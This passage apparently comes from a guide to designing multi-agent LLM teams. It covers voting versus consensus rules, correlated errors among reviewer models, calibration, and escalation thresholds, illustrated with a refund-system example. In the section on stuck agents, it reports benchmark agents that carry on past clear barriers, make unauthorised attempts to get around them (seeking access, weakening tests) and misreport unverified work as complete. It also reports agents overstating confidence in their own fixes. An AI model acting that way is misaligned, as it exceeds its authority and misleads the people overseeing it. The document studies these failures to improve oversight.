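The effect of a team depended heavily on the task. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Agents that exchanged messages as equals scored 9.2% higher than the single agent on web research. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the fixed budget, because each agent in a team gets a smaller share of it, uses some of that share on messages, and has only the information the messages pass on.

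Across all six sets, adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The statistical model behind this finding explains only 37% of the variation in results, so 45% is not a precise limit for coding. If the tendency roughly holds, however, it is a reason not to have a group do a whole coding task that one agent can already do. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the executor passed about 70% of its command-line tasks alone.

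Teams that merely combined separate work also carried more mistakes through to the final result. By Kim and colleagues' measure, these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Voting can cancel out errors when agents answer the same question independently, but a mistake early in a long task affects everything built on it. The shop could therefore let several agents consider the paging method and then have one of them implement it.

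### Setting the limit and skipping the discussion

After agents give their independent first answers, one round of discussion is a sensible default. In Ferreira and colleagues' test, the first round raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and the second by 0.2. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, the first round saves an average of $26 per decision and the second saves $2. A second round may be worthwhile if the first turned up evidence that the other agents have not yet had a chance to check. Before making more rounds the rule, a team should show that they help on its own past decisions.

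The first exchange also has to improve results more than spending the same money on additional independent answers would. The earlier cost comparison assumed that a discussion costs $5. If a vote uses 3.4 times fewer tokens and every token costs the same, the vote costs about $1.50. When both are equally accurate, the discussion is never worth the extra $3.50. If the discussion lowers the chance of error by one percentage point, it pays off when a mistake costs more than $3.50 / 0.01 = $350. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, a mistake has to cost more than $3,500. Many providers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so discussion is somewhat cheaper than this estimate.

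Collecting three independent answers first therefore makes sense. If they agree, the team can usually skip the discussion, because in Hu and colleagues' test, discussing such cases made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Agreement doesn't prove the answer right, so a high-stakes decision still needs another check. If all three differ, a discussion round is a reasonable next step.

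A discussion is still a poor choice for questions that only the owner can answer, such as who may authorise refunds, and for questions that one agent is known to answer much better than the rest.

Three agents choosing between two paging methods can't all give different answers, and a two-to-one split is weak evidence that discussion will help. The shop could instead have one agent write the paging test described earlier and run it on both methods. If paging by page number skips or repeats a refund, the agents have little left to discuss.

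## Choosing the rule that turns several agents' views into a decision

Suppose that after discussing paging, two agents favour page numbers and one favours continuing from the last entry. Under majority rule the shop gets page numbers, but if all three have to agree, there is no decision yet. The team should choose the decision rule before the agents answer, because anyone who knows the votes can pick the rule that gives the result they want.

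### Choosing an option and admitting a change

| Rule | How it works | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of the agents have to agree | Choosing between two options, or admitting a change when false blocks are expensive |
| Two-thirds | At least two-thirds have to agree | Replacing something that already works |
| Unanimity | All agents have to agree | Admitting a risky change |
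| Single veto | One objection blocks the change | Keeping out a specific kind of harm |
| Ranked | Each agent orders the options, and the lowest total of ranks wins | Choosing among three or more options |
| Confidence-weighted | Each vote counts as much as the agent's confidence score | Choosing among options, if the scores have proved accurate |

The shop has to choose a paging method, so it needs a rule that nearly always produces a winner. A proposed change can stay out of the main version, so the rule for that decision only has to set how many objections block the change.

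A unanimity rule lets any one agent block a change if agreement is needed to admit it, but lets any one agent get the change admitted if agreement is needed to block it. The team should therefore write down what happens when the agents don't reach the required number. With three agents, a majority and a two-thirds rule both require two votes, but with five agents a majority is three and two-thirds is four.

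Ranking can settle a case in which every agent has a different favourite. Say three agents consider refund columns in the orders table, a separate refunds table and a general log of payment events:

| | Columns | Separate table | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Each option has one first place, but the separate table wins because it has the lowest total. The drawback is that adding a weak option can shift the totals enough to change the winner.

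Weighting votes by confidence can overturn a majority. If two agents choose page numbers with a confidence of 0.4 each and the third chooses the other method with 0.9, the third wins by 0.9 to 0.8. This improves the decision only if the third agent has good grounds for its confidence. Weights based on measured accuracy, like those for a specialist, are safer than confidence scores that agents give themselves.

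### Seven rules on the same questions

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules. Three agents with different expert roles answered questions from six sets, three mainly testing knowledge and three mainly testing reasoning. All three agents ran on the same model, either the 8-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

Under the three consensus rules, the agents took turns and stated whether they agreed with the previous message. The discussion stopped when more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds, each wrote a final answer, and then they voted. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked.

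With the smaller model, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on the knowledge sets, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on the reasoning sets. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, the master's thesis behind the paper, reports the same experiments and adds a set of maths problems. These are the average scores, leaving out approval voting:

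| Questions | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (questions with several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
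| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Math level 5 (thesis only) | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

Two-thirds of the 13.2-point difference comes from the murder mysteries. Kaesberg advises caution about that set because the small model had trouble following the instructions there, both alone and under the consensus rules. The larger model didn't, and voting's lead on the set disappeared. Across the paper's six sets, the larger model did better with voting on reasoning, by an average of 4.4 points, and with consensus on knowledge, by 0.7. But on maths, which surely requires reasoning, consensus led by 11 points.

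The advice to vote on reasoning questions and seek consensus on knowledge questions rests largely on one reading test, which includes some questions that the text doesn't answer. The consensus rules did better on those questions, and the stricter ones did best. This suggests that a strict rule helps when the right response is to hold back, a situation a little like reviewing a change.

Discussions also lasted longer under voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus, so some of the differences may come from the length of the discussion. With the larger model, voting and consensus both averaged 56.4 across the seven sets, while a single agent that reasoned step by step averaged 60.3. Choosing between these two families of rules is unlikely to help a team much.

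Approval voting was clearly worse. On the general knowledge questions, it produced no decision in 59% of cases with the smaller model, because the agents approved so many answers that there were ties. Kaesberg also showed the voters each agent's confidence, measured in three ways, and found no clear effect. This gives little reason to expect much from weighted votes, though it didn't test them directly.

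### Three reviewers and one change

The numbers matter more when agents decide whether to accept a change. Suppose three agents review changes to the refund code. Each misses 30% of harmful changes and blocks 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

Suppose three agents review each change, and each independently misses 30% of harmful changes and objects to 5% of good ones. If one objection is enough to block a change, a harmful change passes only when all three agents miss it, which happens in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. The rule also blocks 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of good changes, because a good change passes only when no agent objects.

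If two objections are needed, harm passes when at least two reviewers miss it:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

The same formula with 5% in place of 30% gives the share of good changes stopped, 0.7%. If all three reviewers must object to stop a change, a harmful one passes whenever at least one reviewer misses the harm, which happens 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of the time. This rule stops about 0.01% of good changes.

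A single reviewer would let 30% of the harm through and wrongly block 5% of good changes. Majority rule lowers both figures. Blocking a change on a single objection lets far less harm through but nearly triples the false blocks. Requiring three objections is worse than using one reviewer unless false blocks are the main concern.

Real reviewers may be more prone to rejecting correct code than to missing bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on code that describes computer chips. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. If three independent reviewers each reject 20% of good changes, the single-objection rule would block 49% of good changes. A majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, which only matched the best single model.

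*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. They include unstated requirements, extreme edge cases, imagined crashes, and complaints about speed or style. The shop could therefore count an objection only if it names a written requirement and an input that makes the code violate it. This rule would probably remove many false blocks, but it would also miss some real problems that the reviewer can't demonstrate.

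Counting only the objections that a reviewer labels as serious works less well. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers checking another model's work rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Ignoring the milder objections would therefore remove 45% of the false alarms but also 30% of the correct findings. Some of those false alarms may have been real defects, because the study counted pre-existing defects as false alarms.

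### A blind spot that all three have

Now suppose that 20% of harmful changes are invisible to all three reviewers, while each still misses 30% overall. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer misses one of the other harmful changes. Then

0.2 + 0.8*q* = 0.3, so *q* = 0.125.

Under the single-objection rule, all of the invisible harm passes, plus the little that all three happen to miss:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

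| Objections needed to block | Good changes stopped | Harm that passes, independent errors | Harm that passes, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14.3% | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Two | 0.7% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Three | 0.01% | 65.7% | 46.4% |

Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but the single-objection rule now lets through more than seven times as much harm. Its advantage over majority rule shrinks from 18.9 percentage points to 3.3. If false alarms remain independent, it still stops about twenty times as many good changes as majority rule does.

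The shared blind spot can change which rule is worth using. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are harmful and each false block costs $5. Compared with majority rule, the single-objection rule blocks about 133 more good changes, which costs about $660. If errors are independent, it also catches 3.8 more harmful changes, so it pays off when a harmful change costs more than about $175. With the shared blind spot, it catches only about 0.7 more, so it pays off only when a harmful change costs more than about $1,000.

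Adding more reviewers would not help, because ten reviewers with the same blind spot would still let through at least 20% of the harm, and under the single-objection rule they would stop 40% of the good changes. Under the jury theorem, a classical result about voting, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right if each member is right more than half the time, but only if their errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the failure similarly, as a hidden bias that, when active, makes many agents more likely to give the same wrong answer.

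### Why agents make the same mistakes

Three agents that run on one model have the same training. If the model never learned that a certain database command locks the orders table, all three agents lack that knowledge. Randomness in generating answers can make the agents disagree where the model is uncertain, but it can't supply missing knowledge.

Retraining a model from a different random seed doesn't do much to make its errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and measured the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The errors of two versions of one model that differed only in training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

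Even different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were more accurate.

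That last result matters for a team that simply picks the three best models. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time on general questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert a correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

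*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these three, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one of them alone. The formula measures how much the votes reduce statistical uncertainty, so it doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. Adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group was right only 91.5% of the time.

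Voting can still be useful when errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave many combinations of coding tool, model and programming language the same specification for a missile-launch program. They ran each of the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent.

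A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs out of a million. When three programs ran together and the majority determined the output, the average fell to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Voting therefore removed two-thirds of the failures, which is useful, but independent errors would have left only about 0.45 failures per million inputs (3 × (387 / 1,000,000)² as a rate).

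Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In the refund task, "managers approve refunds above $200" may be one such part, because it's unclear whether two $150 refunds on the same order count together. Clarifying that sentence would probably help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

If the shop wants a more varied group, it should compare how the models behave and not just who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their text by testing how well a compression program could reuse patterns from one model's answers in another's. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but this excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. A simpler method is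 to run candidate reviewers on past changes with known faults and count the faults that all of them miss.

### When the agents still disagree

An odd number of agents prevents a tie between two options if all of them vote. With an even number of agents or more than two options, the team needs a fallback and may have to use it often. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives*, had four agents check facts in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as Paris being the capital of France. Each agent examined different links around a fact and judged it correct or incorrect. If the agents disagreed, they discussed the fact for up to three rounds and then followed the majority. They reached agreement in 1.8 rounds on average, but about 12% of cases ended in a two–two tie.

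Teams have tried several fallbacks:

- **The first agent's answer.** In *Voting or Consensus?*, this applies when the agents have still not settled on an answer by the last round. It costs nothing, but it gives the decision to whichever agent happened to speak first.
- **A majority, then chance.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MDTeamGPT*, had medical agents seek unanimity for up to ten rounds, then follow the majority, and pick at random if the votes were tied. A random pick is fine for two acceptable function names but hard to justify for a diagnosis or a database structure.
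- **A summarising judge.** The knowledge-graph system gives tied cases to another agent, which reads the whole discussion and decides.
- **A person.** This is the slowest option, but a person may know something that none of the agents do.

A judge can weigh the reasons instead of counting votes. The full knowledge-graph system was right on 77.5% and 82.8% of cases in two datasets, compared with 73.0% and 71.0% when the agents gave their judgements without discussion. The full system combines discussion, a majority vote and a judge, so these figures don't measure the judge alone. Kaesberg tested a judge that decided every case, not only ties. With the larger model, this judge averaged 57.9 across the seven sets of questions, compared with 56.4 for voting. It did better than voting on four sets and worse on three.

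If the judge runs on the same model as the other agents, it probably has the same blind spots.

The right fallback depends on why the agents disagree. If both options would work and the choice is easy to reverse, a majority vote or a judge is good enough. If the dispute is about a fact that can be tested, a test should settle it. If it is about what the owner wants, the owner should decide.

### How much unanimity is worth

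Agreement is weak evidence when the agents would agree whether or not they were right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates two causes of false agreement. Agents may have the same underlying model, or they may adopt the group's apparent view during the discussion. Collecting answers before the discussion keeps agents from adopting the group's view, but it does not prevent false agreement caused by a shared model.

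In the three-reviewer example, suppose again that 2% of changes are harmful and that none of the reviewers objects to a particular change. If their errors are independent, the chance that the change is harmful falls to 0.06%. If they have the shared blind spot, it falls only to 0.48%, so a team that wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than seven.

In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight first-round answers agreed on 55–59% of the questions in three medical sets, and between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth set, written to be very difficult, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and only 6 of 198 hard science problems, and two of those six were marking errors. Unanimity therefore means more when the models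 differ and the questions have definite answers, but a team needs to measure how reliable it is for its own kind of decision.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports both kinds of error in software work. In one case, three agents read the same specification and all got the byte order wrong. A stronger agent that had not seen their work caught the mistake. In another case, the agents unanimously dismissed a real security flaw because they thought an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file. An agent with a different task then found a way to trigger the flaw with a 4.8-kilobyte file.

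Telling an agent to play devil's advocate is not enough to expose such errors. In *Unanimously Wrong*, that instruction alone changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When the models also received evidence against their answer, they dropped 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that a conversation among similar models is a weaker check than running the code or using another test that doesn't depend on those models. If the refund agents all approve the database script, running it on a copy of the database is a better next step than asking them again.

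### Using disagreement to decide what a person sees

Disagreement costs nothing extra to detect and often marks a case that the agents can't settle reliably. Some disagreements are more informative than others. Of 1,000 changes in the example, with 2% of them harmful, the reviewers would divide like this:

| Reviewers who object | Changes, independent errors | Of which harmful | Changes, shared blind spot | Of which harmful |
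|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 0.06% | 844 | 0.48% |
| One | 136 | 2.8% | 133 | 0.5% |
| Two | 16 | 56% | 12 | 40% |
| Three | 7 | 98% | 11 | 99% |

When two reviewers object and one approves, the change is about as likely to be harmful as harmless, so a person's judgement is especially useful. This happens in only 12 to 16 of every 1,000 changes. A lone objection is about ten times as common and is usually a false alarm. In that case, the shop could first ask the objecting reviewer for a failing test, and involve a person only if the reviewer produces one or if a mistake would be serious. How serious the mistake would have to be depends on what a person's time costs.

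This method can't catch harm that no reviewer sees. With the shared blind spot, about four harmful changes in 1,000 receive no objection, and no rule based on counting objections would send them to a person. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested a similar policy on messages from patients. The system accepted a label when two models agreed and sent the rest to a person, who the simulation assumed was always right. Agreement on cases needing a clinician's urgent attention was unreliable for all five pairs of models tested, so the study recommends that people review urgent and emergency labels even when the models agree.

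## Deciding when an agent must stop and ask a person

When several reviewers disagree, the team can see that a person should look at the decision. An agent working alone gives no such signal, so the team must decide in advance when the agent has to stop and ask. Escalation means passing a decision from an agent or group of agents to a person, and the escalation threshold is the stated condition that requires it.

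### Unsure, unauthorised or stuck

An agent may need a person because it is unsure, lacks authority or is stuck. The refund agent is unsure when it can't tell whether a separate refunds table would break the accounting program. It lacks authority when the next step is to delete the old payment records. It is stuck when the folder of database scripts is read-only and only an administrator can change that.

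An unsure agent needs an answer, an agent without authority needs consent from someone entitled to give it, and a stuck agent needs someone to change its environment. A rule such as "ask when your confidence is low" helps only the unsure agent. Even if the refund agent is 99.9% sure that nobody needs the old records, it has no right to delete them.

Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if any of these is true: its chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than the agent may spend alone. Even an agent that is confident of success must therefore escalate before taking an irreversible action or exceeding its spending limit. The rule has no condition for an agent that is stuck.

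In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for teams of people and agents, the agent labels its reason for stopping, which may be insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. The labels help to get the request to the right person. Counting them can also help to explain frequent stops, which may mean that the agent lacks a tool or a document, that a policy is unclear, or that the agent's limits are too tight.

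Lack of authority is the easiest reason to detect, because the ask and deny rules described earlier apply whatever the agent believes. Uncertainty and being stuck are harder to detect, because the agent has to judge its own situation correctly.

### The threshold for an unsure agent

The cost comparison that chose a route for a whole class also gives a threshold for a single decision. Let *e* be the agent's chance of error, *h* the person's, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is cheaper when the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of asking: (*e* − *h*) · *L* > *c*. The agent should therefore ask when its chance of error is above

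*e*\* = *h* + *c* / *L*

With the earlier figures for the database structure (a $2,000 loss, a $40 question and a person who is wrong 2% of the time), the threshold is 0.02 + 40/2,000 = 4%. Other losses give very different thresholds:

| Loss from a mistake | Ask above this chance of error | The same, if waiting adds $200 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Never | Never |
| $500 | 10% | 50% |
| $2,000 | 4% | 14% |
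| $20,000 | 2.2% | 3.2% |

The threshold never falls below 2%, however large the loss, because asking makes the decision worse when the agent is wrong less often than the person.

*Act or Escalate?* assumes that the person is never wrong and derives the rule that an agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*. For the database structure, this threshold is 98%, compared with 96% when the person's own errors are taken into account. The simpler formula suits questions about what the owner wants, because the owner's answer to those is right almost by definition.

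### Confidence that matches results

The threshold works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 96 of every 100 decisions to which it gives 96% confidence should be right. Suppose the refund agent overstates its confidence by ten percentage points. When it reports 96%, it decides alone, although its real chance of being right is 86%. The expected loss is 0.14 × $2,000 = $280, whereas asking would have cost $80, including the cost of the person's own mistakes.

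Coding agents can be wrong about themselves by far more than ten points. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent on the same model then read each finished change, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actually correct |
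|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Subtracting forty points from every estimate would remove much of the bias, but it wouldn't show which changes the agent should ask a person about. When one correct change and one faulty change were compared at random, the correct one had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work began did a little better, at 53% to 64%, though the difference could be due to chance.

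A drop in an agent's estimate of its chance of success during a task isn't a reliable reason to stop and ask a person either. Estimates fell in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but they fell about as much when the work succeeded as when it failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that the reasoning models it tested were no better than other models at predicting their own success or at updating their predictions during a task.

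Kaddour and colleagues also told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points and cost about twice as much. With GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad changes equally, and a statistical correction based on known results did better. With the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad changes, but the difference could be due to chance. An agent that can run tests has better evidence than these agents had, and newer models may judge themselves better.

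A team can make a similar correction itself by recording the agent's confidence for each decision in a class and later checking which decisions were right. Suppose the refund agent reports 95% for nearly everything and is right 80% of the time. The corrected chance of error is then 20% for nearly every decision. That is above the 4% threshold, so a person should make all the $2,000 decisions in that class. Because the agent reports nearly the same confidence each time, its scores can't separate riskier decisions from safer ones, and the team has to rely on its decision classes instead.

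Training may make an agent's confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome. Its stated confidence became a usable early sign of which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. The clear results came from two simulated text environments, not from coding.

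An agent also has to apply the right threshold to its estimate. *Act or Escalate?* gave eight models an accuracy figure for each prediction, on tasks such as approving loans, and let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the figure was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. By the same measure, two other models would escalate more than half the time at any level of accuracy.

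Stating the costs helped most when the model also reasoned for longer. With both changes, GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. An instruction such as "ask if you are unsure" therefore leaves the threshold for asking to the model's default behavior. The shop should at least tell the agent the cost of a mistake and the cost of a question, but it would be safer to have an ordinary program compare the corrected estimate with the threshold.

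### Agents that are stuck and carry on

An agent can also know exactly what to do and be unable to do it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a test for this called ImpasseBench. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and injected one of twelve blockers into each run, leaving some runs without a blocker for comparison. Ten of the blockers fitted every task and two fitted only some. The blockers fall into four groups:

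| Group | Blockers | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent can't write to the source folder | Check for a way to recover, then ask for help |
| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can edit the code but can't read the tests | Save useful changes and report them as untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | A command fails once | Try again |
| Mistaken task | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

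No simple habit does well on all four groups, because an agent that hands over to a person at the first error fails on the temporary faults, and one that never gives up fails on the lasting barriers.

For each lasting barrier, Chen and colleagues listed what an agent had to observe to have enough evidence that it needed outside help. For example, if the source folder belongs to the system administrator, the agent must have had an edit refused, and must also have either checked who owns the folder or tried to change the permissions and been refused. A program then found the step in each run at which the agent had enough evidence.

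Eight models worked on the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, once with basic tools and once with an extra tool for escalating to a person. This produced 19,371 runs. When a lasting barrier stood in the way, 98.6% of the runs with basic tools gathered enough evidence, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents mostly carried on anyway. These are the results for the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent had enough evidence both times:

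| After the agent had enough evidence | Basic tools | With the escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Used up the step budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Stopped within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Even with the basic tools, an agent could end its run honestly by reporting that it hadn't verified the result. The escalation tool came with instructions to hand over persistent infrastructure problems, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of telling agents that stopping is acceptable. A team can easily add both the tool and the instructions.

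Unsafe requests were unauthorised attempts to get around the barrier, such as seeking access the agent didn't have or weakening the tests. In the runs with lasting barriers, every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop therefore seems to reduce risk as well as wasted computing.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never ran out of steps, even without the tool. With the tool, the share of runs that ran out of steps fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and by 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-Coder 30B requested help in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting barrier. It rarely ran out of steps, because it usually declared the task complete but unverified.

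The tool also caused some premature handoffs. In one of the temporary faults, the agent's environment rejected two calls and then recovered. In ten runs with the tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over without having changed any code. Such handoffs were rare, at about 1% of the runs with this fault, but the instructions should still specify how many times to retry.

For agents that don't use the tool, Chen and colleagues built a monitor outside the model. When error messages match a known pattern, the monitor reminds the agent to review what it can still do and provides a partly completed request. On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's escalation rate at lasting barriers from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the barrier whenever the agent escalated, so escalating could help the agent finish the repair, and the success rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success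 hardly changed on tasks without a barrier.

An agent can stop at the right time and still write a poor request for help. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of the requests, which Chen and colleagues call tickets, and classed 74.1% as containing enough for the recipient to act. Nearly all described the barrier, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. But 35.7% gave only a partial account of the agent's progress, so the recipient might not know what the agent had changed or whether anyone had tested the changes. GPT-5.6 Terra had written some of the tickets itself, although it couldn't see which model wrote each one.

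ImpasseBench uses artificial barriers with fairly clear error messages. Real barriers may be harder to recognise, so the 98.6% figure could be too optimistic for ordinary work.

### Counting refusals

Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks a person after its classifier has refused three actions in a row or twenty in total. If the agent runs without a user interface, as in a scheduled overnight job, the process ends instead because nobody is there to ask.

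Anthropic doesn't stop the agent at a single refusal, because stopping at every false block would make long tasks impractical. At the reported false block rate of 0.4%, an agent would get 20 false blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could reach the total limit even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

The count covers only the classifier's refusals. If the refund agent can't write to a read-only folder, the error comes from the operating system, so the agent could keep retrying without reaching either limit. ImpasseBench's evidence rules are based on the errors themselves. They require three failed calls in a row as evidence of a lasting loss of the agent's environment, because the benchmark's temporary version recovers after two. Chen and colleagues warn that such numbers are specific to the experiment and are not general limits on useful retries.

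The shop could use both kinds of rule, keeping the refusal count and also having the agent investigate the cause when the same error occurs three times. If fixing it requires outside help, the agent should save its work and write a request. An overnight job should do this before its process ends, so the owner finds an explanation in the morning.

### Searching, asking or carrying on working

Sometimes an agent lacks information that it might be able to find. Suppose the refund agent doesn't know how long after a purchase a customer can ask for a refund. The answer may be in the shop's help pages or old emails, or only the owner may know it. Searching takes time and may fail, but asking interrupts the owner.

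*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice mathematically. In each short period of time, an agent can search for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question and continue searching or working while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

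*q*(*k*) = *p* · *α* · (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p* · (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The denominator is the probability of failing *k* times in a row. That happens if the records don't contain the answer (1 − *p*), or if they do and every search misses it. The numerator is the probability that the records contain the answer, *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the results are:

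| Failed searches so far | Calculation | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 / 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.15 / 0.7 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.075 / 0.55 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.0375 / 0.475 | 8% |

Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. The agent should stop searching when another attempt would take more effort than it is likely to save.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay, and 1 for the person's time in giving an answer. The person is available in half the periods. If an agent has already asked and has no other work, a successful search avoids a penalty of 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait of two periods, a total of 3. Searching is therefore worthwhile while *q* × 3 is above 0.1, where *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds. In this example, *q* stays high enough until five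 searches have failed.

How soon the agent should first ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If the penalty is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

An agent with other work may do better to ask earlier. If it has nothing else to do, waiting for an answer wastes its time, so it may as well search first. If it still has to build the refund screen, it can do that while it waits, whereas a search would delay the screen. Suppose one search settles whether the answer is in the records, and the odds that it is are even. An agent without other work searches first and needs the person half the time. An agent with one period of work left asks immediately, which is still the better policy even though it raises the chance that the person has to answer to 75%.

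Letting an agent withdraw a question can also increase the number of answers while reducing the total loss, because the agent gives up less by asking early. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

### Several agents and one owner

If several agents share one person, answering one delays the others. One way to order their questions is to score each question on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, then answer the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it depends only on the asking agent's own task.

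Their example has three agents with no other work and a person who answers one question per period. Agent A's task is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Agent B's delay cost is 1 and its chance is 10%. Agent C's delay cost is 0.5, and only the person knows its answer. The expected total costs are:

| Agents that need an answer | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
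|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
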